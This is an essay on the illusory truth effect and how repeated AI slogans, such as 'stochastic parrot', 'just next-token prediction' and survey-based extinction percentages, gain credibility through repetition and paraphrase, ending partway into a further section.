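# The illusory truth effect and repeated slogans in debates about AI risk

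## How repetition makes a statement seem truer

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer because one has encountered it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with trivia, and have since looked for it in advertising, rumours and news. Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is another natural place to look, because much of that argument relies on stock claims, which are short claims or labels repeated in nearly the same wording, often without their source. For example, a sceptic says that a language model, a system trained on text to predict and produce text, is "just next-token prediction" (a token is a word or part of one). Someone alarmed says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. That figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.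 It is often quoted with a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of both terms vary. People who follow the subject have seen such claims many times, along with arguments for and against them. The illusory truth effect is only the increase in perceived truth that comes from the repetition itself.

### The standard experiment

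*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an early survey by Allport and Lepkin, in which people were more likely to believe rumours they had heard before than unfamiliar ones. A survey cannot show whether hearing a rumour before made people believe it, because people may hear more of the rumours that their own circle believes. Testing this requires an experiment that controls which rumours people hear.

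Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, on three occasions two weeks apart. The statements came from areas such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible but unlikely to be known. They included the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false statement "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". Only some statements appeared in every session. Truth ratings for these rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings for the others did not change.

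Most later experiments have an exposure phase, a delay and a test. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), for example, participants first saw 64 trivia statements, half of them true, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sports, which made them read the statements without judging whether they were true. At the test they saw 16 of the old statements mixed with 16 new ones and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones, here 4.80 minus 4.12, or 0.68. The same people took further tests, with different statements each time, after a day, a week and a month, and the effect shrank to 0.39, 0.27 and 0.14. Across all four tests, 85% of the 567 participants rated old statements higher on average.

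Henderson and colleagues had a separate group rate 240 candidate statements beforehand and kept the 128 that people were least sure about, which left room for the ratings to change. They also rotated the statements, so that each was repeated for some participants and new for others. The repeated statements therefore cannot have scored higher merely because they were more plausible.

### Fluency and reference

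The most common explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement. This explanation came after the discovery, and Bernstein (2005) notes that Hasher and colleagues did not frame their finding in those terms. On this account, reading a sentence once makes it easier to read again. The reader notices the ease without connecting it to the earlier reading, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of the effect on opinions, relays one argument in defense of this habit, which is that a matter has one true account and many false ones, so people are likely to encounter the true one more often than any of its rivals. Ease is therefore somewhat informative in ordinary life, but it misleads when a sentence has become familiar for reasons unrelated to its truth.

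If repetition makes statements seem truer by making them easier to process, then ease from any source should raise truth ratings. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments in which people judged statements truer when the font was easy to read or the speaker easy to understand. It should also be possible to reverse the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood, and Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, point to earlier work that did this. However, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, repetition works very reliably, but other ways of making a statement easier to process, such as changing its visual contrast, have given mixed results.

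Fluency should also fade, so the fluency account predicts a smaller effect after a longer delay. Another account predicts a larger one, because people who forget where they read a statement may attribute it to a more credible source than a psychology experiment. Henderson and colleagues measured a steady decline over a month, which fits the fluency account and counts against the other.

According to the referential theory, proposed by Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom, a statement seems true to the extent that a person already has knowledge of the things its words refer to and that knowledge is coherent. *The illusory certainty* gives the example "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey." Someone who knows that condors are large, and that California has large birds of prey, already has fitting links between the parts of the sentence. If the sentence named a sparrow hawk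 instead, the parts would fit badly. Repetition strengthens the links between a statement's concepts, so they cohere better the next time the person encounters it. The theory predicts that a paraphrase should also benefit, because it connects the same concepts in the same way, and that a sentence that reuses the words but connects them inconsistently should not.

These accounts overlap more than they compete. Hassan and Barber present coherence in memory as one source of fluency. *Illusory implications* reports three preregistered experiments whose results are harder to explain by fluency. People who had read in passing that the Tour de France has been held every year since 1903 later rated the truth of statements that followed from this or were related to it, such as that the race was still held during both world wars. Their ratings rose or fell depending on what the earlier sentence implied,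 whereas a feeling of ease should only raise them. The paper concludes that people to some degree believe what they read, even in passing. If so, fluency explains only part of the effect of repetition.

### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies, published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature. Correcting for this gave an average g of 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44).

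Suppose that ratings of repeated and new statements follow independent normal distributions with equal spread, and that the mean for repeated statements is 0.37 standard deviations higher. If one rating is drawn from each, the repeated statement gets the higher rating with probability Φ(0.37/√2), or about 60%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With no effect, the probability would be 50%. Real ratings come in discrete steps, and the same people usually rate both kinds of statement, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect and is not an experimental result.

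Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, assembled individual responses from 59 studies. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, repetition raised the average by 0.08, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect varied more between people than between statements or experiments. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, found smaller shifts of 0.08 and 0.15 of a point on a six-point scale.

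Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust the pooled average. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, abandoned a planned meta-analysis because too many papers omitted the variances needed to compute an effect size. Ye and colleagues faced the same problem and estimated the missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes and the missing correlations between old and new ratings for 282. Substituting the lowest or highest values seen elsewhere moved the average only between 0.35 and 0.44. That is reassuring about the average, though papers that omit their variances may also differ in other ways. Ye and colleagues also had some concern about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, chiefly because researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the effects in those studies did not differ significantly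 from those in the other 43.

The effect varies so much that the average, 0.37, is a poor guess for any particular situation. Ye and colleagues' estimates of the variance within and between studies imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the underlying effects, which is larger than the average itself. Differences in design account for roughly 37% of the variance between studies. The table gives Ye and colleagues' separate averages for different designs, which are not adjusted for other differences between the studies.

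| What differed | Group | g (95% interval) | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | Trivia-type statements | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) | 309 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | 43 |
| | Claims (opinions, marketing) | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.73) | 12 |
| Truth of the item | True | 0.46 (0.36 to 0.56) | 83 |
| | False | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.42) | 81 |
| | Unverifiable | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.49) | 12 |
| Wording | Identical | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.44) | 350 |
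| | Reworded, same meaning | 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91) | 16 |
| Delay before test | None | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) | 135 |
| | Same day | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 138 |
| | Up to a week | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.50) | 47 |
| | More than a week | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) | 41 |
| Task at first exposure | Passive reading or listening | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) | 73 |
| | Unrelated task | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | 213 |
| | Judging truth | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 78 |
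| Cue at first exposure | None | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50) | 287 |
| | "True" | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.88) | 33 |
| | "False" | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) | 40 |
| Warning before exposure | Given | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 163 |
| | Not given | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.57) | 41 |
| Warning before test | Given | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) | 66 |
| | Not given | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.49) | 41 |

Slogans about AI most resemble the groups of statements with the least data. Many are closer to opinions than to trivia, some are hard to verify, and people reword them as they pass them on. The figure of 0.47 for claims comes from 12 effect sizes and does not differ reliably from the figure for trivia. The 0.31 for unverifiable statements also comes from 12, and that group includes meaningless sentences as well as opinions. The 0.63 for reworded statements comes from 16 and does not differ reliably from the figure for identical wording. We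 can conclude that the effect survives a paraphrase, as both accounts predict, but not that a paraphrase strengthens it. The figure for headlines may be lower because many headline studies took their items from social media without choosing ones whose truth was in doubt.

Almost all of the evidence also comes from people who rated old and new statements together. Only five effect sizes come from designs in which separate groups rated the old and new statements, and these average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. If fluency makes a statement seem truer only when the statement feels easier to process than those around it, the usual design may favour finding an effect.

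### What weakens it

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. The average effect was 0.47 after passive reading, but when people had judged the truth of each statement on first seeing it, the average was 0.10, with an interval that includes zero.

In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report two large experiments with claims about invented products. Participants saw 60 claims, some labelled "Advertising", some labelled "Study" and some with no source, and then rated the truth of those 60 and 60 new ones. In the first experiment, 527 people only read the claims at the start, and they later rated the old ones as truer than the new. The advertising label did not significantly reduce their ratings. In the second, 519 people instead rated the truth of each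 claim when they first saw it, and they later rated old and new claims as about equally true. Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, but both groups came from the same online panel and saw the same materials, and earlier studies had found the same pattern.

Bell and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a statement leaves a mental tag, "true" or "false", which a person can later recall instead of relying on how easy the statement is to process. Advertising claims got slightly lower ratings than other repeated claims in the second experiment, as one would expect if some tags survived. A simpler possibility is that people remember their first answer and try to be consistent. Either way, the protection depends on memory and may not last long. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect returned after a week even though participants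 had judged the statements at the start.

Cues that a particular statement is false go further. In the pooled data they reversed the effect (−0.18), so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Feedback that a statement was false, an unreliable source and qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" all reduced the effect, but simple labels had no reliable influence. Each of these comparisons rests on 2 to 16 effect sizes, and individual studies have found that the effect persists despite a doubtful source or a qualifier.

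General warnings, which tell people that some statements are false but not which ones, made no reliable difference in the pooled data. This comparison is a weak test, because many papers did not report what participants had been told and Ye and colleagues excluded studies of interventions meant to reduce the effect. Results from single studies are more encouraging. For example, Bell and colleagues cite work by Madeline Jalbert and co-workers in which a warning about the share of false statements substantially reduced the effect.

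### Beyond the second encounter

The pooled average describes people who had encountered a statement once before the test, because Ye and colleagues left out experiments with more exposures. People encounter a well-known slogan far more often. Ye and colleagues also left out experiments that asked for agreement or belief instead of a truth rating.

In the larger of Hassan and Barber's two experiments, 57 people saw trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, they rated the truth of these and new statements on a six-point scale. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once averaged 4.26, and those seen 9, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first exposure added 0.62 of a point, more than the next eight together (0.52), and the eighteen after that added 0.09. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, and differences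 beyond nine repetitions were not statistically significant.

The samples were small, all the statements were true, and the repetitions were all in one sitting, so the curve may flatten at a different point for a phrase that someone encounters twice a week for years. Also, no one in the experiment appeared to be trying to persuade the participants. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which readers saw one sentence, that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations, up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them. They then trusted the speaker less, which brought their ratings back down.

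## How "stochastic parrot" and "just next-token prediction" became verdicts on AI

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of building ever larger language models. The paper discusses the energy used in training, the prejudices in text collected from the internet, and the research effort spent on raising benchmark scores. The phrase appears late in the paper, in a passage on why people find meaning in computer-generated text. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution, and "to parrot" means to repeat without understanding.

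Bender and colleagues took their example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group, it produced questions and answers, including a detailed biography of the group's leader. Such text seems coherent because readers habitually infer what a speaker means. Bender and colleagues argued that nobody had meant anything by this text, because the model had learned only from the form of language. They worried about text for which nobody is accountable. They also described how fluent output can hide errors, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

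The passage and the pages around it make at least three claims. One is that the model only recombines sequences it has already seen. Correct results that nobody had written down before, or evidence of structured calculation inside the model, would count against this claim. Bender and colleagues knew GPT-3 differed from older n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, but "haphazardly stitching" describes the older models better.

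Another claim is about what language models can do. Bender and colleagues wrote that the models did not understand language. They cited studies in which researchers altered tests of understanding to remove accidental cues that the models had been relying on. If models kept succeeding on new problems without such cues, that would count against this claim.

Another claim, about communication, is that people intend something by their words and answer for them, while a language model does neither. Higher test scores are not evidence against this. A footnote suggests asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. If a company accepted that responsibility, part of the objection would weaken, though the model itself might still intend nothing.

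Someone who calls a model "just a stochastic parrot" may mean any of these. If new results refute the claim about ability, they can keep using the phrase and defend it as a point about accountability, perhaps without noticing that they have changed the subject.

### From description to insult

The phrase soon spread beyond research. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 8,000 citations of the paper and mentions headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* to the *Thailand News*. The American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". The paper also drew attention because Google reportedly dismissed two of its co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, over its criticism of the company's technology.

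In *Unsafe AI for Education*, an October 2024 interview, the linguist Emily Bender was mostly glad that "stochastic parrot" had caught on, but disliked two of its later uses. People invested in AI had treated it as a caricature of the paper's argument and an insult to the models, and some had then used it to insult other people. Bender said the phrase is "just a description" when applied to a language model, meaning that the system handles only the form of language and has no inner life.

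This answers the charge of changing the claim if the phrase describes only that. People may dispute whether models have an inner life, but benchmark scores will not settle that. Elsewhere in the interview, however, Bender draws conclusions about performance. She says that a model always works with a likely next word, so when its output is true or useful, "that's by chance". This claim is testable, because a system that is right only by chance should not be reliably right on hard questions.

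Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, imagined students telling a language model to clone TikTok, take its users and music, and write the program in 30 seconds. Bender replied that this showed complete ignorance of how language models work and that a model cannot do it on instruction. Schmidt's scenario is partly fanciful, since writing a program does not bring over another company's users. But a description of how a model produces words does not establish whether it can write the program.

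### How a language model produces text

The slogan "just next-token prediction" is a similar claim in more technical words. It accurately describes the first stage of training, in which developers train a base model, a language model that only continues text. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written p(next token | preceding tokens). Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next. To write, the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

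Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Any probability distribution over texts can be expressed as a series of next-token predictions, including one that gives correct proofs much higher probability than incorrect ones. Writing one token at a time therefore does not by itself limit what a text can contain. Whether a given training method can produce a model that writes correct proofs is a separate question.

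Post-training follows this stage and makes the model follow instructions, solve tasks or give preferred answers. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect which continuations training has rewarded instead of estimating how internet text would continue.

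Piper (2026), in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, illustrated the difference with GPT-2, a small base model that runs on a laptop. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history, instead of answering Rutherford B. Hayes. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 treated those words as part of the story too and continued with a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter. A modern chatbot given the same request wrote a weak poem about Hayes.

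Piper was replying to Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models write by making statistical guesses about the next word, not by thinking. Piper called this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely technically false but still mislead. In Piper's view, almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from work done after the base model is trained.

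A reader objected in the comments that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that post-training shifts the predictions but nearly all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right that tuned models still produce tokens one by one, so whether Piper is correct that they are "not, in fact, simply next-token predictors" depends on what "simply" is meant to exclude.

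The GPT-2 example also exaggerates the effect of post-training because GPT-2 is much smaller than a modern chatbot as well as untuned, as Piper acknowledged. GPT-3 was a base model too, and in the example that Bender and colleagues used, it answered questions without instruction tuning, in a format it had supplied itself. Much of the ability may therefore come from the base model, with post-training making it easier to use. This weakens Piper's account of where the ability comes from, but it does not support the slogan, because it suggests that learning to predict text can itself produce considerable ability.

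*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a position between Piper's and the reader's. It accepts that current models predict tokens, but lists "just next-token predictors" among the misconceptions because ability depends on the whole system. For example, GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In such a system, some of the predicted tokens are commands, and their results are added to the text the model uses for its next prediction.

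### The work that "just" does

"Language models predict the next token" describes how a program runs. Adding "just" turns it into a claim that the program cannot reason, understand or do anything of much importance. That claim assumes that predicting the next token never requires those abilities. People who use the slogan rarely defend this assumption, and it is doubtful. Predicting the last line of a detective story, for instance, is easier after working out who committed the crime.

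*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic describes a system in lower-level terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes from that description that it cannot have some mental capacity. By the same reasoning, people could not think, because their brains consist of cells exchanging chemicals. The paper does not conclude that language models think. It argues that good performance is not enough evidence either, and that researchers also need to examine how a model processes information internally.

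*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as saying that many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be reduced to next-token prediction, given a good enough model. This could mean that the tasks need less intelligence than people thought, or that predicting text well needs more. People who say "just next-token prediction" assume the first interpretation.

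*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the objections to Piper's article. It argues that the slogan confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet someone solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training for prediction can produce a system whose internal steps look nothing like guessing which word usually follows another.

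Alexander's evidence comes from a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, of how the model predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare quantities. This is strong evidence that the model is not just a table of word frequencies. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because line length is part of a text's form, and Bender claimed that models have access only to form.

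Training models to predict the next token may still have drawbacks. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a planning problem on which models trained this way fail, even after training on many examples similar to those in the test. The paper attributes the failure to the training method rather than the type of network. A claimed limit needs this sort of evidence, with a specific task and a proposed cause, so that other researchers can check whether a different training method removes the problem.

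### A test from mathematics

Results from late 2026 refute "just next-token prediction" if the phrase means that language models cannot produce original and correct reasoning. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and standard methods take about n³ steps for n points. After decades without substantial improvement, computer scientists hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

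*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. It lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The 3SUM improvement saves only about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, so its importance is theoretical. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but the model instead developed the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

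Claude's algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast methods normally compute every entry. The algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 so that it skips operations needed only for unwanted entries. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem of this type, in order to argue that the problem was hard. Now that it has a fast algorithm, the same conversions speed up 3SUM and shortest paths.

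Most of the argument's ingredients had already appeared in print, as a defender of the parrot metaphor could point out. But much of mathematics combines known ideas, and the difficult part was finding the right combination. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed. "Haphazard" is also a poor description of an argument whose main results have passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The model also could not have relied on accidental cues in a test, as Bender and colleagues said earlier models did, because nobody knew the answer.

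In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed retraction, while several without one had. Language models can therefore do original mathematics, but that does not make all their mathematics reliable, let alone their writing on subjects where no program can check it.

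These results do not refute the claims about communication. A correct proof does not show that the model intended to communicate anything, and Lean cannot take responsibility for a paper. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote that they took full responsibility for theirs. Bender and colleagues had argued that generated text lacks this human accountability.

Whether people understand the results is also a separate question. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it. They were responding to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems, which they call industrial pollution because human attention is limited.

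Researchers began absorbing the 3SUM result quickly. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain. Hundreds of manuscripts arriving at once are harder to absorb, and DeMillo and Lipton's concern about attention applies even if every proof is correct.

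### "So are you"

The parrot metaphor also produced an opposite slogan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Others say that people, like chatbots, are "prediction machines". Bender objected that Altman's comparison belittles people to make larger claims for AI systems, and that people who know a language always experience its form and meaning together.

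Alexander supports the comparison with predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. On that theory, people are predictors at the same level of description as language models. Alexander calls the analogy close but not exact, and allows that the differences may matter. The argument against "just" does not depend on the theory, since the comparison with evolution makes the same point.

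The slogan about people goes further, because it treats a similarity in how brains and models learn as proof that they understand in the same way. Like "just next-token prediction", it assumes that how a system learns determines what it understands. But two systems can both learn by prediction and still differ in what they predict, how they can act on their predictions and what they learn.

Alberto Romero, an AI writer who leans towards the side that uses the parrot metaphor, saw a problem on both sides about two years after the 2021 paper. In *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, Romero recalls that "stochastic parrot" at first captured something important about GPT-3, namely that it produces sentences without intending anything. But after seeing the phrase everywhere, Romero thought it had become "a symbol—like a flag—not an argument", and thought the same of "prediction machines".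 Romero considered Altman's tweet a particularly bad case because it suggested there was nothing left to discuss. Romero advised writers to stop using metaphors as arguments on their own and to say where each comparison stops being accurate.

Romero described what people signal by using a phrase, but did not measure whether repetition makes them believe it. Processing fluency might add to the effect, though experiments on full statements may not carry over to a two-word metaphor. Repetition can also irritate people. The reader who objected to Piper's article complained that constant announcements of AI's importance felt like a coordinated propaganda campaign. Another reader, who shared Piper's frustration with the parrot slogan, warned that people were treating its failure as proof of the most extreme predictions, such as superintelligence within ten years. Evidence that a model can do more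 than its critics said does not establish when further advances will come.

Later reactions to the phrase fit Romero's description. In *on flocks* (2026), a writer who had used the parrot metaphor describes going viral on the social network Bluesky after stepping back from it. The writer had done so only for systems in which AI agents carry out tasks. Aaronson's title about the Riemann hypothesis mocked people who still call the models parrots, but many readers missed the irony and asked how Aaronson could use such a demeaning term for systems that had just proved the hypothesis.

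## How extinction probabilities and AGI dates come to sound settled

Percentages and dates are harder to recognize as slogans than "stochastic parrot" because they look more like research findings, and some do come from research. A well-known example is the claim that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim goes back to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. Each person received a random subset of the questions. One question asked how likely it was that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The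 162 people who answered it gave a median of 10%.

Another 149 people estimated the chance of AI causing the same outcomes for any reason, and their median was 5%. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that different people had answered the two questions and that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If most people answer in round numbers, the median can double when the share who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. AI Impacts also suggested that a specific story may seem more likely than a general one because it better fits people's idea of how a disaster happens.

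Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced how the claim spread. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, stated on a website that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. His version kept the loss of control but dropped "disempowerment", and it generalized from 162 respondents to all AI researchers. The physicist Max Tegmark, writing in *Time*, mentioned a survey but also left out the loss of control, so his sentence described the broader question, for which the median answer was 5%. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the answer to "over 700 top academics", but that was the number who answered any part of the survey.

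In an online discussion about people who deny what AI can do, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI later offered a looser version of the claim as a fact to tell people who doubt the danger. The volunteer said that about half of all published AI researchers see a significant chance of human extinction from AI this century. This replaced "at least 10%" with "significant" and added a deadline that was not in the 2022 question. Others in the discussion were mocking sceptics for repeating "stochastic parrots". The illusory truth effect survives paraphrase, so each version of the claim could make the next one feel familiar.

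Sundin's main objection was that the question had a response rate of 4%. That figure is correct, since 162 of the 4,271 people contacted answered it (3.8%), but most of the other survey respondents never saw the question. AI Impacts chose at random who would get it, so the 162 are a fair sample of the 738 people who responded to the survey. Sundin counted 81 of the 162, or half, who gave a probability of 10% or more. The random assignment adds a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The more serious problem is that 83% of the people contacted did not respond to the survey at all, and their views may differ.

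Sundin also objected, fairly, that people had quoted the question with the higher median. But a third question, with 559 answers, came close to supporting the slogan. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, while a quarter gave it no chance. No slogan came from the averages, which were 24% for an extremely good outcome and 14% for an extremely bad one.

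### The larger survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with researchers from six conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people contacted, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: gave at least 10% | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: gave at least 10% |
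|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | – | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 50% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The larger survey partly supports a claim that people had first repeated on thin evidence. Harris's version describes the respondents fairly well, provided that "extinction" includes disempowerment. Tegmark's is slightly too high, and the version with "this century" is about nine points too high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build such systems, summarizes the result both briefly and accurately. It cites the lowest figure, 38%, and says that this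 figure describes survey respondents and assumes AI that outperforms people at all tasks.

Critics thought the survey leaned towards alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. The question in the first row of the table includes this assumption, but the other three do not. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions specified no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to its funding from effective altruists, a movement that treats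 AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers some of this. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that few quit in protest at the later questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the median, but the slogan is about the share of people who answered above 10%, and the FAQ does not compare the groups on that measure. It also does not meet Mitchell's objection, because even a good sample from six venues cannot represent researchers who publish elsewhere.

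AI Impacts also acknowledges not knowing how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Some wrote in other disasters, and the group warns that summarizing the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Harris and Tegmark both omitted this qualifier.

Asking AI researchers what worries them most gives a different impression of the field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 of them, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". But someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something likelier or nearer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts notes that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of 4%.

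AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, but the FAQ, which dates from after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, still lists the new results as "coming soon". So in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used the 2023 data for its human comparison. Kauk asked 241 language models the broader extinction question and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers ranged from 0% to 70%.

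Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Copying may not fully explain the figures, because more expensive models gave higher ones, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Someone who asks several chatbots and keeps hearing "about 10%" will get the impression that researchers agree, when they do not.

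### What a p(doom) leaves out

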